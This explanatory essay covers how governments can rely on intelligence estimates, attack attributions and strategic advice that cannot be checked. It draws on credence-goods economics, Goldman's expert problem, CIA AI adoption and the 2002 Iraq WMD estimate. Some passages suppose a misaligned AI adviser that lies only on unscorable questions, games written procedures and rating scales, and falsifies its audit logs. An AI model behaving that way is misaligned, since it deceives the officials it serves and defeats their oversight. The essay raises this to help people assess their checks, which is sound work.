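# Relying on Threat Assessments, Attack Attribution and Strategic Advice That Cannot Be Checked

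## Why estimates, attributions and recommendations are hard to check

People who defend a country, a company or a computer network act largely on others' judgements. An intelligence agency warns a government that a neighbour is preparing for war. A security firm tells a bank who broke into its network, or a planning staff advises a minister to choose sanctions over a military response. AI systems now do some of this work, and the recipient usually cannot check whether the judgement is right.

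Some defensive work can be checked directly. If an AI system reports that a certain input crashes a web server, an engineer can run the input and see whether the server crashes. The result does not depend on who found the input, how, or why. If the same system reports that a certain state will probably attack its neighbour within a year, the engineer has no comparable test to run. She can ask how the system reached its view, look up how well it did on earlier questions, or ask other advisers, but each of these gives her evidence about the adviser and only indirectly about the attack.

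### Three kinds of judgement

An *estimate* is a judgement, with a stated or implied probability, about something unknown or still to come. An *attribution* is a judgement about who carried out or ordered an attack. A *recommendation* is advice to choose one course of action over others. The *ground truth* is the fact against which any of these could be checked. The *adviser* is the person, agency or AI system that produces them.

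Estimates are hard to check because the truth becomes known too late. A government deciding whether to mobilise cannot wait a year to learn whether the warning was correct. Even when an estimate concerns a present fact, such as whether a foreign laboratory is making a weapon, the answer may come only when an archive opens or inspectors reach the site.

Waiting may not make an attribution easier to check. The people who know who ordered the attack have good reason to keep quiet, and they may have planted evidence to incriminate someone else (a false flag). In November 2026, *CIA, ODNI unclassified intelligence system hacked* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported a breach of an unclassified system belonging to the CIA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies. Press reports linked the breach to ARTEX, an open-source program that uses a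 language model to automate attacks. A Chinese engineer wrote ARTEX, but the identity of the attackers remained unclear, according to *CIA Hack Linked to AI Tool the FBI Warned About* (IBTimes UK, 2026). Anyone can download an open-source tool, so its author's nationality is weak evidence of who used it.

Recommendations are hard to check because advice to do one thing rather than another is a claim about two futures, and only one of them happens. If a minister imposes sanctions and the crisis passes, nobody can observe how the same crisis would have gone with a military response. Even complete knowledge of what happened would not settle whether the advice was good.

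Warnings are also hard to check once someone has acted on them. Suppose an adviser puts the chance of an invasion at 70%, the government reinforces the border, and no invasion comes. The troops may have deterred the enemy, or the enemy may never have meant to invade; the visible record is the same. The adviser was estimating what would happen if the government carried on as before, which it didn't. Anyone who scores advisers by whether an invasion took place will therefore count some good warnings as false alarms, and the advisers whom governments heed will be marked down most.

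Even when nobody interferes with the event, one outcome is weak evidence about a probability. An adviser who gives an attack a 70% chance also gives a 30% chance of no attack, so neither result contradicts her. An outcome can only support her forecast over a rival's, or the reverse. If the rival said 50%, an attack favours her by a factor of 70/50, or 1.4, and no attack favours the rival by 50/30, or about 1.7. If 70% is the right figure every time, it takes roughly 36 independent forecasts of this kind before the evidence favours her by 20 to 1. Calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen, must therefore be measured over many questions, and a government seldom faces the same strategic question 36 times.

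### Credence goods

Economists have studied such services since 1973, when Michael Darby and Edi Karni introduced the term *credence good* for a service whose quality the buyer cannot judge even afterwards (*The Economics of Credence Goods*). Standard examples are repairs, medical treatment and a taxi ride in an unknown city. The buyer can tell whether the car runs or the pain stops, but not whether she needed the service she got, or sometimes even which service she got. The seller knows because he makes the diagnosis, and he can use that knowledge to cheat her. *Credence Goods, Costly Diagnosis, and Subjective Evaluation* (2014) counts medical and legal advice among the classical examples, and such advice resembles intelligence work.

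*Credence Goods and Fraudulent Experts* (2001) gives examples in which neither a good nor a bad outcome shows whether the expert was right. If a mechanic replaces brake shoes too early, the new ones work just as they would have if the old ones had been faulty, so the driver doesn't learn whether she needed them. Similarly, a quiet border after a heeded warning does not show whether the warning was needed. A wisdom tooth may start to ache even though it was healthy at the last check-up, and an attack that follows a reassuring estimate likewise does not prove that the analysts were careless.

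Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006) observe in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* that even after paying, a buyer may worry that she was charged for work nobody did or for treatment she did not need. An intelligence agency could mislead its government in the same two ways, by claiming to have done a thorough analysis that it never made or by inflating a threat. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer (2020) attribute the problem to the expert knowing more than the buyer before the sale, and often after it as well.

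Intelligence estimates are, if anything, harder to check than car repairs. A driver can see whether the car stops when she brakes, and she can take it to another garage, which will examine the same brakes and has seen hundreds like them. A government that receives an estimate of a foreign leader's intentions is dealing with a single person, whom no second analyst can examine directly.

### The layperson and two experts

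What can a buyer in this position reasonably do? The philosopher Alvin Goldman gave the question its best-known form. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, imagines a novice who hears two putative experts contradict each other. She has no opinions in the field that she trusts enough to decide between them, and she cannot become an expert before she has to choose. A later reply, *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* (2024), sets out her options: she can try to settle the issue herself, which is unpromising because the experts by assumption know far more, or she can assess the reliability of the people who testify. Goldman takes the latter road and lists five kinds of evidence that she might use:

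- the arguments that each expert offers and the replies to them
- agreement from other experts
- appraisals of the two by "meta-experts", including formal credentials
- evidence of the experts' interests and biases
- their past track records

Four of the five correspond to substitutes for a direct check that governments already use: a disciplined method of analysis, a scored track record, and several independent sources.

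An expert's method is part of the argument for a conclusion, and much of that argument is what Goldman calls esoteric: a novice can judge neither the premises nor how strongly they support the conclusion. She can still notice when one expert rebuts every point and the other leaves the rebuttals unanswered, which Goldman takes as a real but inconclusive sign that the first has greater expertise. He puts much less weight on quick and smooth delivery, since skilled debaters and coached witnesses have it too. Fluency is even weaker evidence with a language model, which writes fluently whether or not it is right. Intelligence agencies try to improve on this evidence with structured analytic techniques, which are written step-by-step procedures meant to expose an analyst's assumptions and reduce bias. An outsider can then see whether the analyst followed the steps, but only empirical testing can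 show whether following them makes conclusions more accurate.

Agreement and appraisals both amount to asking more people, and Goldman treats credentials as a form of agreement by the authorities who grant them. He then shows, with the probability calculus, when more people add anything. Let X and Y be two advisers who both assert a hypothesis H. Together they should multiply the odds on H by

[P(X asserts H | H true) ÷ P(X asserts H | H false)] × [P(Y asserts H | X asserts H, H true) ÷ P(Y asserts H | X asserts H, H false)]

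The left-hand bracket is the evidence from X's word alone, and the right-hand bracket is what Y adds. If Y repeats whatever X asserts, the right-hand bracket equals 1 and Y adds nothing. The same is true if Y follows X only 40% of the time, provided that Y is as likely to follow X when X is wrong as when X is right.

Suppose each adviser warns of an attack in 80% of the cases where one is coming and in 20% of the cases where none is. A single warning multiplies the odds of an attack by 4, raising a starting probability of 10% to about 31%. Two independent warnings multiply the odds by 16 and raise the probability to 64%. If the second warning is a copy of the first, the probability stays at about 31%, and further copies don't change it. Intelligence officers call the human version circular reporting, in which one source reaches an analyst by several routes and she counts it as several sources.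 AI systems that share training data may similarly make correlated errors.

Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence a novice has for judging experts. But a novice seems to need expertise to tell whether an expert's past answers were right. Goldman answers that a statement only specialists can judge at one time may be easy for anyone to check later. In 2000, only specialists could say whether there would be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on April 22, 2130, but on that day anyone there will be able to tell. Someone who is repeatedly right about such things shows her expertise to people who do not share it. Goldman admits that novices often cannot get this evidence. A juror, for example, cannot look up how the expert witnesses did in the past.

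Many defence judgements would be hard to check even if access were not a problem. An eclipse prediction is easy to check because the day comes, everyone can see the result, and the prediction has no effect on the sun. An estimate may take years to test, and a heeded warning changes the event it was about. Many attributions and practically all recommendations can never be checked against an outcome, so an adviser's record has to come from other, easier questions.

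The remaining kind of evidence concerns the adviser's interests and biases. Goldman cites a 1999 study by Mark Friedberg and colleagues of research on new cancer drugs. The study found unfavourable conclusions in 38% of the studies sponsored by nonprofit organisations and in 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Such evidence bears on whether the adviser is trying to tell the truth, and none of the three substitutes corresponds to it.

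### Mistaken and misaligned advisers

A mistaken adviser tries to give the right answer but sometimes fails, while a misaligned adviser has different aims from the people it advises and may mislead them. Goldman considers both, distinguishing experts who have a reason to lie from sincere experts whose interests bias their opinions without their noticing. The dishonest mechanic in the credence-goods literature is misaligned but competent, because he finds out what is wrong with the car and then sells a different repair.

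Mistaken and misaligned advisers err in different places, which matters to anyone who relies on the three substitutes. A mistaken adviser errs where the evidence is thin or the method weak, and people can find some of those errors because the answers eventually become known. A misaligned adviser can choose when to be wrong. It could answer 199 scoreable questions honestly and lie on the one that nobody will ever score. Its record would be excellent but useless for the question that mattered, because a record is evidence about a new judgement only if the adviser reached it in the same way as the earlier ones.

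Checking an adviser's method is little better. A misaligned adviser can complete every step of a written procedure but leave out one document or give one source slightly too much weight, and the paperwork will make the false conclusion look more careful than a bare assertion would. Comparing several sources is risky because they may share a motive. Two honest advisers who work from different data will rarely make the same mistake, but several copies of one misaligned AI system might all mislead in the same direction without communicating. In Goldman's terms, the right-hand bracket would then be close to 1.

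Evidence of interests should help here, and Goldman thinks it is often among the easier things for a novice to find out. A novice can ask who pays a human expert, but an AI system isn't paid. A government can see the developer's commercial interests, but not any unintended aims the system itself may have. This does not show that a particular system is misaligned, but a government that cannot rule out misalignment needs to know which of its checks would still work if the system were misaligned.

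### AI in the CIA's analysis

In September 2026 the CIA's journal, *Studies in Intelligence*, published *AI and expertise*, an article on delegating analysis to AI by a counterintelligence analyst who uses the pen name William Martin. It starts from the idea that all intelligence is delegation, because decision-makers hand over their "senses and sense-making" to a service that can go where they cannot. A policymaker cannot sit in on another government's deliberations, so a case officer recruits someone who can. On this account policymakers have always relied on credence goods, whose quality they cannot check for themselves. An analyst who passes part of the sense-making to an AI system is in the same position unless she redoes the work.

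CIA deputy director Michael Ellis said in a speech on April 9, 2026 that the agency had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time, and that it had had more than 300 AI projects in the previous year. Accounts differ on how much of the work the AI did. Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026) says only that the agency used AI to generate the report. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) describes it as "written without human involvement", and The Decoder's *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms*, citing Politico, calls it fully autonomous. None of the three articles gives the report's subject or explains how anyone checked it, so it is hard to judge how significant the report was.

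Ellis expects AI "co-workers" in all of the agency's analytic platforms within two years, according to Semafor, and expects officers to manage teams of AI agents within a decade. He said the tools would not do the analysts' thinking, but the tasks he listed include helping to draft key judgements, the conclusions a busy official reads first, and checking drafts against the agency's tradecraft standards. If similar models do both jobs, the check may have the same faults as the draft.

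The Cipher Brief's *After the Intelligence Cycle* makes a more hopeful argument. Finished reports usually leave out the hypotheses that an analyst rejected and the biases that she weighed in her sources, but AI tools could record all of this in a log that others can search and audit. If an adviser made a mistake, a reviewer could use the log to find the step that failed. The log would be less reliable if the system were misaligned, because the system could falsify the entries it writes.

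Ellis wants to buy from more than one AI company so that no single firm can constrain the CIA. The policy might also bring in models with different weaknesses. Joint work among the human agencies has declined. A Reuters investigation, excerpted in Drudge Retort's *US Intelligence Sharing Has Fractured Under Trump* (2026), found that in 2025 the CIA stopped co-authoring assessments with the National Intelligence Council, which combines the agencies' views, and has recently resumed doing so on some. The CIA says it "participates fully". An ODNI official also disputed that output had fallen far, according to RadarOnline's *Intelligence Rift Deepens Under Trump as CIA Stops Co-Authoring Reports* (2026). If Reuters is right, policymakers have had fewer documents showing where the agencies disagree.

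The pressure to adopt new technology faster comes from inside the profession as well as from its chiefs. In *Software-Defined Intelligence*, published in the same issue of the CIA's journal, Schlickenmaier, a former senior analyst at the agency, warns that the intelligence community risks becoming obsolete unless it changes. The CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, said in the summer of 2026 that no approach to new technology is free of risk and that the agency could not wait for one that was. DiMolfetta (2026), in *CIA will take ‘smart risks’ and ‘course correct’ as it adopts AI*, reports that he promised to correct course along the way. Correcting course is a reasonable plan for translation, one of the CIA's 300 projects, because a second linguist can find the errors within the hour. But the agency may not learn that an estimate was wrong until after the government has acted on it, and it may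 never learn that an attribution or a recommendation was wrong.

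## The 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons

Governments sometimes learn that an estimate was wrong. In October 2002 the US intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. The United States and its allies invaded in March 2003, and could then search the suspected sites, read the files and question the scientists. They found almost none of what the agencies had described.

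The fullest public reconstruction of the estimate is *Case Study*, a chapter of the March 2005 report by the Weapons of Mass Destruction (WMD) Commission, a presidential commission led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb. The commissioners had access to every document behind the agencies' judgements on Iraq's WMD, and they interviewed hundreds of officials.

### What the agencies judged and what searchers found

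A National Intelligence Estimate is a joint written judgement by the US intelligence agencies. Senators asked for one on Iraq's weapons in September 2002, during a debate about military action. According to the Senate Intelligence Committee's *The Rapid Production of the October 2002 National Intelligence Estimate*, the agencies had made no comprehensive joint assessment of those weapons since December 2000. They issued the new estimate on October 1.

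The National Intelligence Council's *Iraq's Continuing Programs for Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2002) includes confidence ratings for its key judgements, which describe the evidence behind them. The agencies had high confidence that Iraq possessed forbidden chemical and biological weapons and missiles. They had moderate confidence that it had no nuclear weapon yet but was likely to have one by 2007 to 2009. They had low confidence about when Saddam Hussein would use such weapons, whether he would attack the United States, and whether he would share the weapons with al-Qaeda.

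The Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country after the invasion, completed its main report on September 30, 2004, two years after the estimate.

| Judgement in October 2002 | Confidence | Finding of the Iraq Survey Group |
|---|---|---|
| Iraq has chemical weapons | High | Iraq destroyed its undeclared stockpile in 1991, with no credible sign of later production |
| Iraq has biological weapons | High | Iraq destroyed its stocks in 1991 and 1992; no evidence of mobile plants |
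| Iraq has missiles that exceed the UN range limit | High | Correct |
| Iraq is rebuilding its nuclear programme | Moderate | Iraq made no attempt to do so after 1991 |

The agencies also had high confidence that they were failing to detect portions of Iraq's programmes. The analysts had reason to believe this, because after the 1991 Gulf War they had discovered a nuclear programme far larger than they had estimated. But the belief made their main conclusion very hard to disprove, since anyone who held it could read an empty warehouse as a sign of good concealment. The CIA's nuclear analysts told the WMD Commission that only specific information from a well-placed, reliable human source could have led them to conclude that Iraq was not rebuilding its nuclear programme.

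### The aluminium tubes

The nuclear judgement depended mainly on Iraq's attempt to buy high-strength aluminium tubes, which the agencies learned about in March 2001. They later obtained samples from an intercepted shipment. CIA analysts thought the tubes were rotors for gas centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium. The Department of Energy, which has most of the government's nuclear expertise, thought Iraq more probably wanted them for the Nasser 81, an 81-millimetre rocket.

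This part of the estimate could have been checked at the time. The tubes had the same dimensions and material as the rocket tubes that Iraq had declared to international inspectors in 1996. The Army's National Ground Intelligence Center nevertheless judged it highly unlikely that the tubes were for rockets. Its two main rocket analysts did not know the dimensions of the Nasser 81 rocket, although the Energy Department had published them in August 2001. In early September 2002, a CIA officer suggested getting the specifications of the Italian rocket that Iraq had probably copied. The agency rejected the idea because it had already decided that the tubes were for centrifuges.

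The evidence that the tubes were meant for centrifuges was weaker than it looked. Oak Ridge National Laboratory found that tubes of this diameter could enrich uranium, but inefficiently. Iraq would have needed 10,000 to 14,000 of these centrifuges to make one bomb a year. It was seeking enough tubes for 100,000 to 150,000, and the Energy Department pointed out that no country pursuing a bomb had ever run so many. The agencies also took the price, up to $17.50 a tube, as a sign that the tubes were a high priority, but an American manufacturer quoted the department $19.27 for a less precise version.

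At the meeting to coordinate the estimate, the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the National Security Agency and the agency for satellite imagery sided with the CIA. The Energy Department and the State Department's Bureau of Intelligence and Research (INR) dissented, so the majority, four agencies to two, was wrong. The Army centre's agreement had also made the CIA more confident, but it was worth little because the centre had not looked up the rocket. The two dissents were not fully independent either, because INR accepted the technical judgement of the Energy Department's experts, though it also had its own reasons, such as the huge quantities and Iraq's lack of secrecy about the purchase.

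The dissenters disagreed with each other about whether Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme. INR found the evidence inadequate to show a coherent effort to do so. The Energy Department rejected the tubes as evidence but still agreed that Iraq was rebuilding, partly because of a report that Iraq had sought uranium in Niger. Its analyst denied any political pressure, but conceded to the commission that the department had not wanted to say before the war that Iraq was not rebuilding. Air Force intelligence dissented separately on Iraq's drones, which it thought were mainly for reconnaissance.

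Such dissents help only people who see them. Three days after the estimate, the agencies published an unclassified paper with almost identical key judgements, according to the Senate Intelligence Committee's *White Paper on Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction Programs*. The classified text opens with "We judge that Iraq has continued" its weapons programmes. The public version, the CIA's *Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction Programs* (2002), omits "We judge that", so an opinion reads as a fact. Even readers who had the dissents did not always take account of them. After the White House released parts of the classified text in July 2003, including INR's objection, King (2003), a Republican congressman, told the House that the text clearly stated the agencies' "consensus view" on Iraq's nuclear ambitions.

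### One informant and a hundred reports

The biological judgement relied on an Iraqi chemical engineer code-named Curveball. He told a foreign intelligence service that Iraq was making biological agents in mobile plants. That service refused to let the Americans question him, but passed its notes to the DIA's Defense HUMINT Service, which handles human sources. Between January 2000 and September 2001, the Defense HUMINT Service circulated almost 100 reports from him.

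In the estimate, the agencies said their information about the mobile plants came from multiple sources. Three other people had described the plants, in one report each. One of the three came through the Iraqi National Congress, an exile group. The Defense HUMINT Service declared him a fabricator in May 2002 but failed to recall his report, and analysts were using it again by July. Another of the three withdrew his story in October 2003.

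Counting Curveball's reports separately would have the same effect as circular reporting. Suppose that an official puts the odds that the plants exist at 1 to 4, a probability of 20%, and that each independent report multiplies those odds by 4. Two such reports give:

1/4 × 4 × 4 = 4, or odds of 4 to 1, a probability of 80%

If both reports come from one informant, she should count them once:

1/4 × 4 = 1, or even odds, a probability of 50%

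The mistake adds 30 percentage points without adding any evidence. An official who believed she had four independent sources of this quality would reach odds of 64 to 1, or about 98%. If the informant would tell the same story whether or not the plants existed, his report should multiply the odds by 1 and leave her estimate at 20%. The CIA later suspected that Curveball was such an informant and had invented the plants to win permanent asylum.

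People find this correction hard to make. *Judgment and Decision Making Under Uncertainty* (Mandel, Navarrete and colleagues, 2019) describes experiments by Fiedler and colleagues in which repetition alone distorted how people used information spread across a group. The commissioners noticed a similar risk in the President's Daily Brief, where a run of articles on one topic looked like confirmation even when they all relied on one source. Officials also took one another's confidence as a sign that evidence existed. A CIA division chief heard in the autumn of 2002 that Curveball might be a fabricator, but at first thought it "no big deal" because he assumed the agency had other sources.

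Curveball's story passed the analysts' tests because they did not test his central claim, about mobile weapons plants. The story was detailed and technically plausible, and satellite images showed buildings where he had placed them. At a heated meeting in December 2002, a CIA operations officer objected that the images proved only that he had been to the site, and that he could have taken some of the rest from published material. A deceptive source can surround a false claim with true details. There had been evidence against the claim since 2001, when two foreign services noticed that images of the site showed a wall across the path that the mobile plants supposedly used. Analysts speculated that Iraq had put up a temporary wall to mislead them.

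Colin Powell, the secretary of state, presented the mobile plants to the UN Security Council on February 5, 2003, and the commission found no evidence that anyone had told him of the doubts. Evidence from other sources exposed Curveball. Travel records showed that he was abroad when, by his account, he saw an accident at a plant kill 12 people in 1998. When CIA officers finally questioned him in March 2004, he could not explain the wall. The agency recalled his reports that May.

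The claim of a uranium deal between Iraq and Niger also relied on one bad source. A foreign intelligence service supplied three reports of the deal, which the CIA later traced to forged documents. The US embassy in Rome received copies of the documents in October 2002, but the CIA did not examine them for months. Experts at the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, saw at once that they were forgeries. One document described a meeting on "Wednesday, July 7, 2000", but that date was a Friday.

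### What the inquiries blamed

The Senate Intelligence Committee reported first, in July 2004. It concluded that the agencies had overstated most of the major judgements or lacked the intelligence to support them. It blamed groupthink, a shared presumption so strong that analysts took ambiguous evidence as proof and managers did not use existing procedures for challenging assumptions. It also faulted the agencies for having too few human sources in Iraq.

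Lord Butler, a former head of the British civil service, published his review of British intelligence in the same month. He put more of the blame on the sources, finding that the Secret Intelligence Service had checked some of its informants poorly and relied on reports passed through long chains of people. He also thought that analysts had overcorrected for their underestimates before 1991. He found no deliberate distortion, but he thought the government's public dossier made the evidence seem firmer than it was.

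The WMD Commission blamed poor collection, weak vetting of sources and analysis that started from assumptions. It also criticised what it called layering, in which analysts build one judgement on another and drop the uncertainty of the earlier one. If each of three judgements is 80% likely given those before it, the chance that all three are true is only about 51%.

Analysts estimated Iraq's chemical weapons stockpile at 100 to 500 tonnes, based mainly on Iraq's production capacity and gaps in its accounts of its weapons. They thought much of the stockpile was new because satellite images seemed to show more activity at ammunition depots. But the collection of images of Iraqi weapons sites had more than doubled between 2001 and 2002 without the analysts' knowledge, so part of the apparent increase in activity may simply have reflected the larger number of images. One senior analyst said that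 he and his colleagues had been moving towards the view that Iraq did not have much of a chemical weapons programme, until Curveball's reports on biological weapons reversed that shift.

The commission found no evidence that political pressure had changed the judgements, and reported that analysts universally denied it. Their denials are relevant evidence, but the analysts had an interest in the answer. The Carnegie Endowment's *You Can't Handle the Truth* (2005) objected that the inquiry left open whether too much pressure from the White House had caused the problem. The cause matters for the remedy, because a commission that blames analytic methods will recommend better methods.

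### Directive 203

Congress ordered an overhaul in 2004, and the newly created ODNI issued analytic standards for all the agencies in 2007. The U.S. Intelligence Community dates later revisions to January 2015 and June 2023. Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (ODNI, 2015), requires analysis to be objective, free of political considerations, timely and based on all available sources. It also sets nine tradecraft standards, most of which address something that went wrong in 2002.

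Analysts must describe how good their sources are, including each source's access, motives and possible bias. The directive strongly encourages them to state which sources matter most to the main judgements. Readers of such a statement would have learned that the claim about mobile plants depended on one man whom the CIA had never questioned. Analysts must also separate information from assumptions, and explain what follows if an assumption is false. In 2002 they would have had to do this for the assumption that Iraq was hiding weapons.

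Another standard requires analysts to express probability with words from a fixed scale, on which "likely" or "probable" means 55–80% and "very likely" means 80–95%. They must not state confidence and likelihood in the same sentence, because the two are easily confused. An analyst can be highly confident that a coin has a 50% chance of landing heads. Similarly, the statement of "high confidence" that Iraq possessed biological weapons did not give policymakers a probability.

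The directive also requires analysts to assess plausible alternatives, such as the possibility that the tubes were for rockets, and to acknowledge significant contrary information. They must explain any change from earlier judgements. That rule would have covered the shift from saying that Iraq could have biological weapons to saying that it had them, which was based largely on Curveball's word. The other two standards, on relevance to the customer and on visual information, have less to do with whether a judgement is right.

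The remaining standard requires analysts to make accurate judgements, but a supervisor reading a new estimate cannot know whether they have. Readers using ODNI's rating scale mark this item by whether a judgement is "unclear", "conditioned" or "unconditioned", which describe its wording. Van Gelder (2019) noted in *The ODNI Rating Scale Issues Abound* that the document describing the scale did not appear to be publicly available.

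### Do raters agree?

A quality check of this sort is useful only if two people reach similar verdicts on the same report. Marcoci, Burgman and colleagues tested this in *Better Together* (2019) with 15 raters who were used to marking essays and had, or were working towards, research degrees. After two hours of training, each rater scored the same 64 reports on four invented intelligence problems. The researchers used eight of the nine standards, leaving out the one on changes from earlier judgements because the invented problems had no earlier judgements to compare.

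They measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when raters agree more closely. By the convention they adopted, values under 0.40 are poor, those from 0.60 to 0.74 are good and those above 0.75 are excellent. The correlation was 0.366 for a single rater, 0.498 for the average of two raters, 0.608 for the average of three and 0.897 for the average of all fifteen. When the researchers dropped the standard on visual information, which raters applied very inconsistently, the correlation for three raters rose to 0.759.

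Marcoci and colleagues therefore advise using at least three raters and treating a verdict from only one with extreme caution. Averaging ratings tends to cancel out each rater's quirks, but it doesn't remove a misreading that all the raters share. The study's raters were new to intelligence, and every problem came with the information needed to solve it. Experienced assessors might agree more, though real reports are harder to judge.

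The study did not test whether high-scoring reports are more often right, and even perfect agreement among raters would not show that they are. Some raters complained of box-ticking. One said the scale gave too much credit for blatantly separating information under headings, and another said a report could score very well without addressing the question. A misaligned adviser that knew the scale could tailor a misleading report to score well.

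### Would better analysis have changed the answer?

The political scientist Robert Jervis reviewed the official inquiries in 2006 and thought they overstated what better analysis could have achieved. He agreed that the analysts had made serious errors, but thought that correcting them would have made the agencies less certain without reversing their conclusion. Iraq had used chemical weapons, hidden its programmes and obstructed inspectors, and the simplest explanation was that it still had something to hide. Almost nobody proposed the account that the Iraq Survey Group later gave, in which Saddam destroyed his stocks to escape sanctions while trying to appear strong. Jervis also criticised the inquiries for studying only a failure. Analysts who turn out to be right also fit ambiguous evidence to what seems plausible, so finding this habit in a failed estimate does not show that it caused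 the failure.

The commissioners conceded that the starting hypothesis was reasonable, and doubted that more attention to Iraqi politics would have changed the judgements.

Richard Betts, another political scientist, had argued in 1978 that intelligence failures are inevitable. Evidence about an enemy is ambiguous, and officials interpret it through what they already believe. Procedures meant to correct one error tend to encourage another. If analysts stress the worst case, they raise false alarms, and if an agency appoints a permanent devil's advocate, colleagues learn to ignore him. Betts expected reform to bring small improvements and advised governments to plan for being wrong. Iraq fits his argument, because the agencies underestimated its weapons before 1991, resolved not to be fooled again, and overestimated them in 2002.

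Reformers reply that less certainty would have been worth having. The commission thought the agencies could have been "less wrong" and, more importantly, more candid about how little they knew. Certainty affects decisions even when the most likely answer stays the same. A government that would go to war at 80% certainty might hold back at 50% and wait for more information. More was coming, since inspectors returned to Iraq in the autumn of 2002, and before the war the IAEA concluded that the tubes were probably for rockets. Jervis's argument is compatible with this reply, because it is a much stronger objection to expecting the right answer from better methods than to reforms meant to make agencies candid about their uncertainty.

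It is unclear whether Directive 203 has produced that doubt or made estimates more accurate. Robert Cardillo, then a deputy director of national intelligence, wrote in 2010 that it brought rigour to the agencies' work and made analysts accountable for results. Mandel and Tetlock (2018), in *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence*, reply that respected insiders based the profession's methods on common sense, and that the agencies adopted them without systematic tests. They suggest that some current practices may make analysis worse. They also criticise the structured analytic techniques that many analysts use to weigh alternatives. These are easier to test because an experimenter can set a problem with a known answer.

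## Experimental tests of the analysis of competing hypotheses

The best-known structured analytic technique is the analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH), which Richards Heuer developed at the CIA. Mandel and Tetlock trace his interest in such methods to the case of Yuri Nosenko, a KGB officer who defected to the United States in 1964. Many at the agency believed Moscow had sent Nosenko to deceive them. Heuer concluded that they had not tried hard enough to find other explanations for the events that made them suspicious.

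American and British intelligence handbooks both recommend ACH. The American handbook, published in 2009, describes it as highly effective for large amounts of data but cites no evidence. When members of an online forum suggested in 2010 that somebody should test ACH, Heuer doubted that a test was necessary. He wrote that he would be inclined to ignore an experiment that did not replicate exactly how the agencies used ACH, and to "stick with my common sense judgment". Researchers have tested ACH, and most of the results are disappointing.

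### How the method works

Heuer's chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* sets out eight steps:

1. List the possible hypotheses, preferably with colleagues who see the problem differently.
2. List the significant evidence and arguments for and against each one.
3. Draw a matrix with the hypotheses across the top and the evidence down the side, and mark how consistent each item is with each hypothesis.
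4. Reconsider the hypotheses, and delete evidence that does not help to tell them apart.
5. Rank the hypotheses by trying to disprove them. The one with the least evidence against it comes first.
6. Check how much the ranking depends on a few items, which might be mistaken or planted.
7. Report how likely all the hypotheses are, including the losers.
8. Name future events that would change the ranking.

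In step 3, the analyst compares every item of evidence with every hypothesis, so she should notice when her favourite evidence fits the alternatives equally well. Heuer's example is a fever, which shows that a patient is ill but does little to identify the illness.

Step 5 distinguishes ACH from an ordinary list of pros and cons. In a common version, the analyst scores each cell from −2 (highly inconsistent) to +2 (highly consistent) but adds up only the negative scores. A hypothesis that four items strongly support and a fifth strongly contradicts therefore totals −2. It ranks below a hypothesis whose only relevant evidence is one mildly inconsistent item, which totals −1. The rule may owe something to the philosopher Karl Popper, who argued that evidence can refute a scientific theory but never prove it. One black swan refutes the general claim that all swans are white, but a single piece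 of evidence will rarely refute a claim about a particular case, such as "this state is building a bomb."

### An example in which the count misleads

Suppose a foreign army has massed near a border, and an analyst is considering whether it is preparing an attack (H1) or holding an exercise (H2). She starts by treating the two as equally likely, then estimates how probable each of four observations would be under each hypothesis.

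| Evidence | Probability if H1 (attack) | Probability if H2 (exercise) |
|---|---|---|
| No call-up of reservists | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Diplomats' families still in the capital | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Field hospitals near the border | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| New fuel depots near the border | 0.9 | 0.5 |

If she counts every probability below 0.5 as an inconsistency, there are two marks against an attack and none against an exercise. Under ACH she should prefer the exercise. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities, gives the opposite answer. If the four items are independent, she can multiply the figures in each column:

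H1: 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.1296

H2: 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.09

P(H1) = 0.1296 ÷ (0.1296 + 0.09) ≈ 59%

The count misleads the analyst because it leaves out evidence that supports a hypothesis. The missing call-up favours an exercise by a factor of 1.5, and the field hospitals favour an attack by a factor of 1.8. She counts the missing call-up against H1, the attack hypothesis, but doesn't count the field hospitals in its favour. A finer scale would not help as long as she adds up only the negative scores.

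Step 4 can make the analysis worse. The hospitals and the fuel depots count as consistent with both hypotheses, and the American handbook advises analysts to treat such evidence as unimportant. If she deletes both rows, she loses her two strongest pieces of evidence, and even applying Bayes' rule to the rest would put the chance of an attack at only 31%.

The matrix also doesn't record the starting probability. If attacks were rare and she had begun at 20%, the same evidence would raise the chance of an attack to only 26%, but the marks would be the same. The matrix doesn't show when two pieces of evidence have the same cause, either. A single order might have moved both the hospitals and the fuel, in which case she should not count them separately.

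Mandel and Tetlock point out that Heuer's method leaves even the meaning of "consistent" to the analyst. One analyst might ask how probable field hospitals are if an attack is coming (90% here), and another how probable an attack is given field hospitals (64%, starting from even odds). A third might ask whether field hospitals seem typical of an attack, which is the kind of mental shortcut that ACH is supposed to prevent.

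Heuer warned analysts not to let the matrix dictate their conclusions, so he could reply that an analyst who follows its count of inconsistent evidence is using it too mechanically. But if she can overrule the count whenever it looks wrong to her, it no longer protects her from her own biases.

### Experiments with analysts

The MITRE Corporation, a non-profit that does research for the US government, ran an early controlled test in 2004, which Paul Lehner and colleagues published in 2008. Participants weighed explanations for the explosion that killed 47 sailors on the battleship USS Iowa in 1989. The researchers measured confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. ACH reduced this bias among participants with no intelligence background but had no effect on the professional analysts. The sample was small, and participants worked alone, although Heuer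 recommended working with colleagues.

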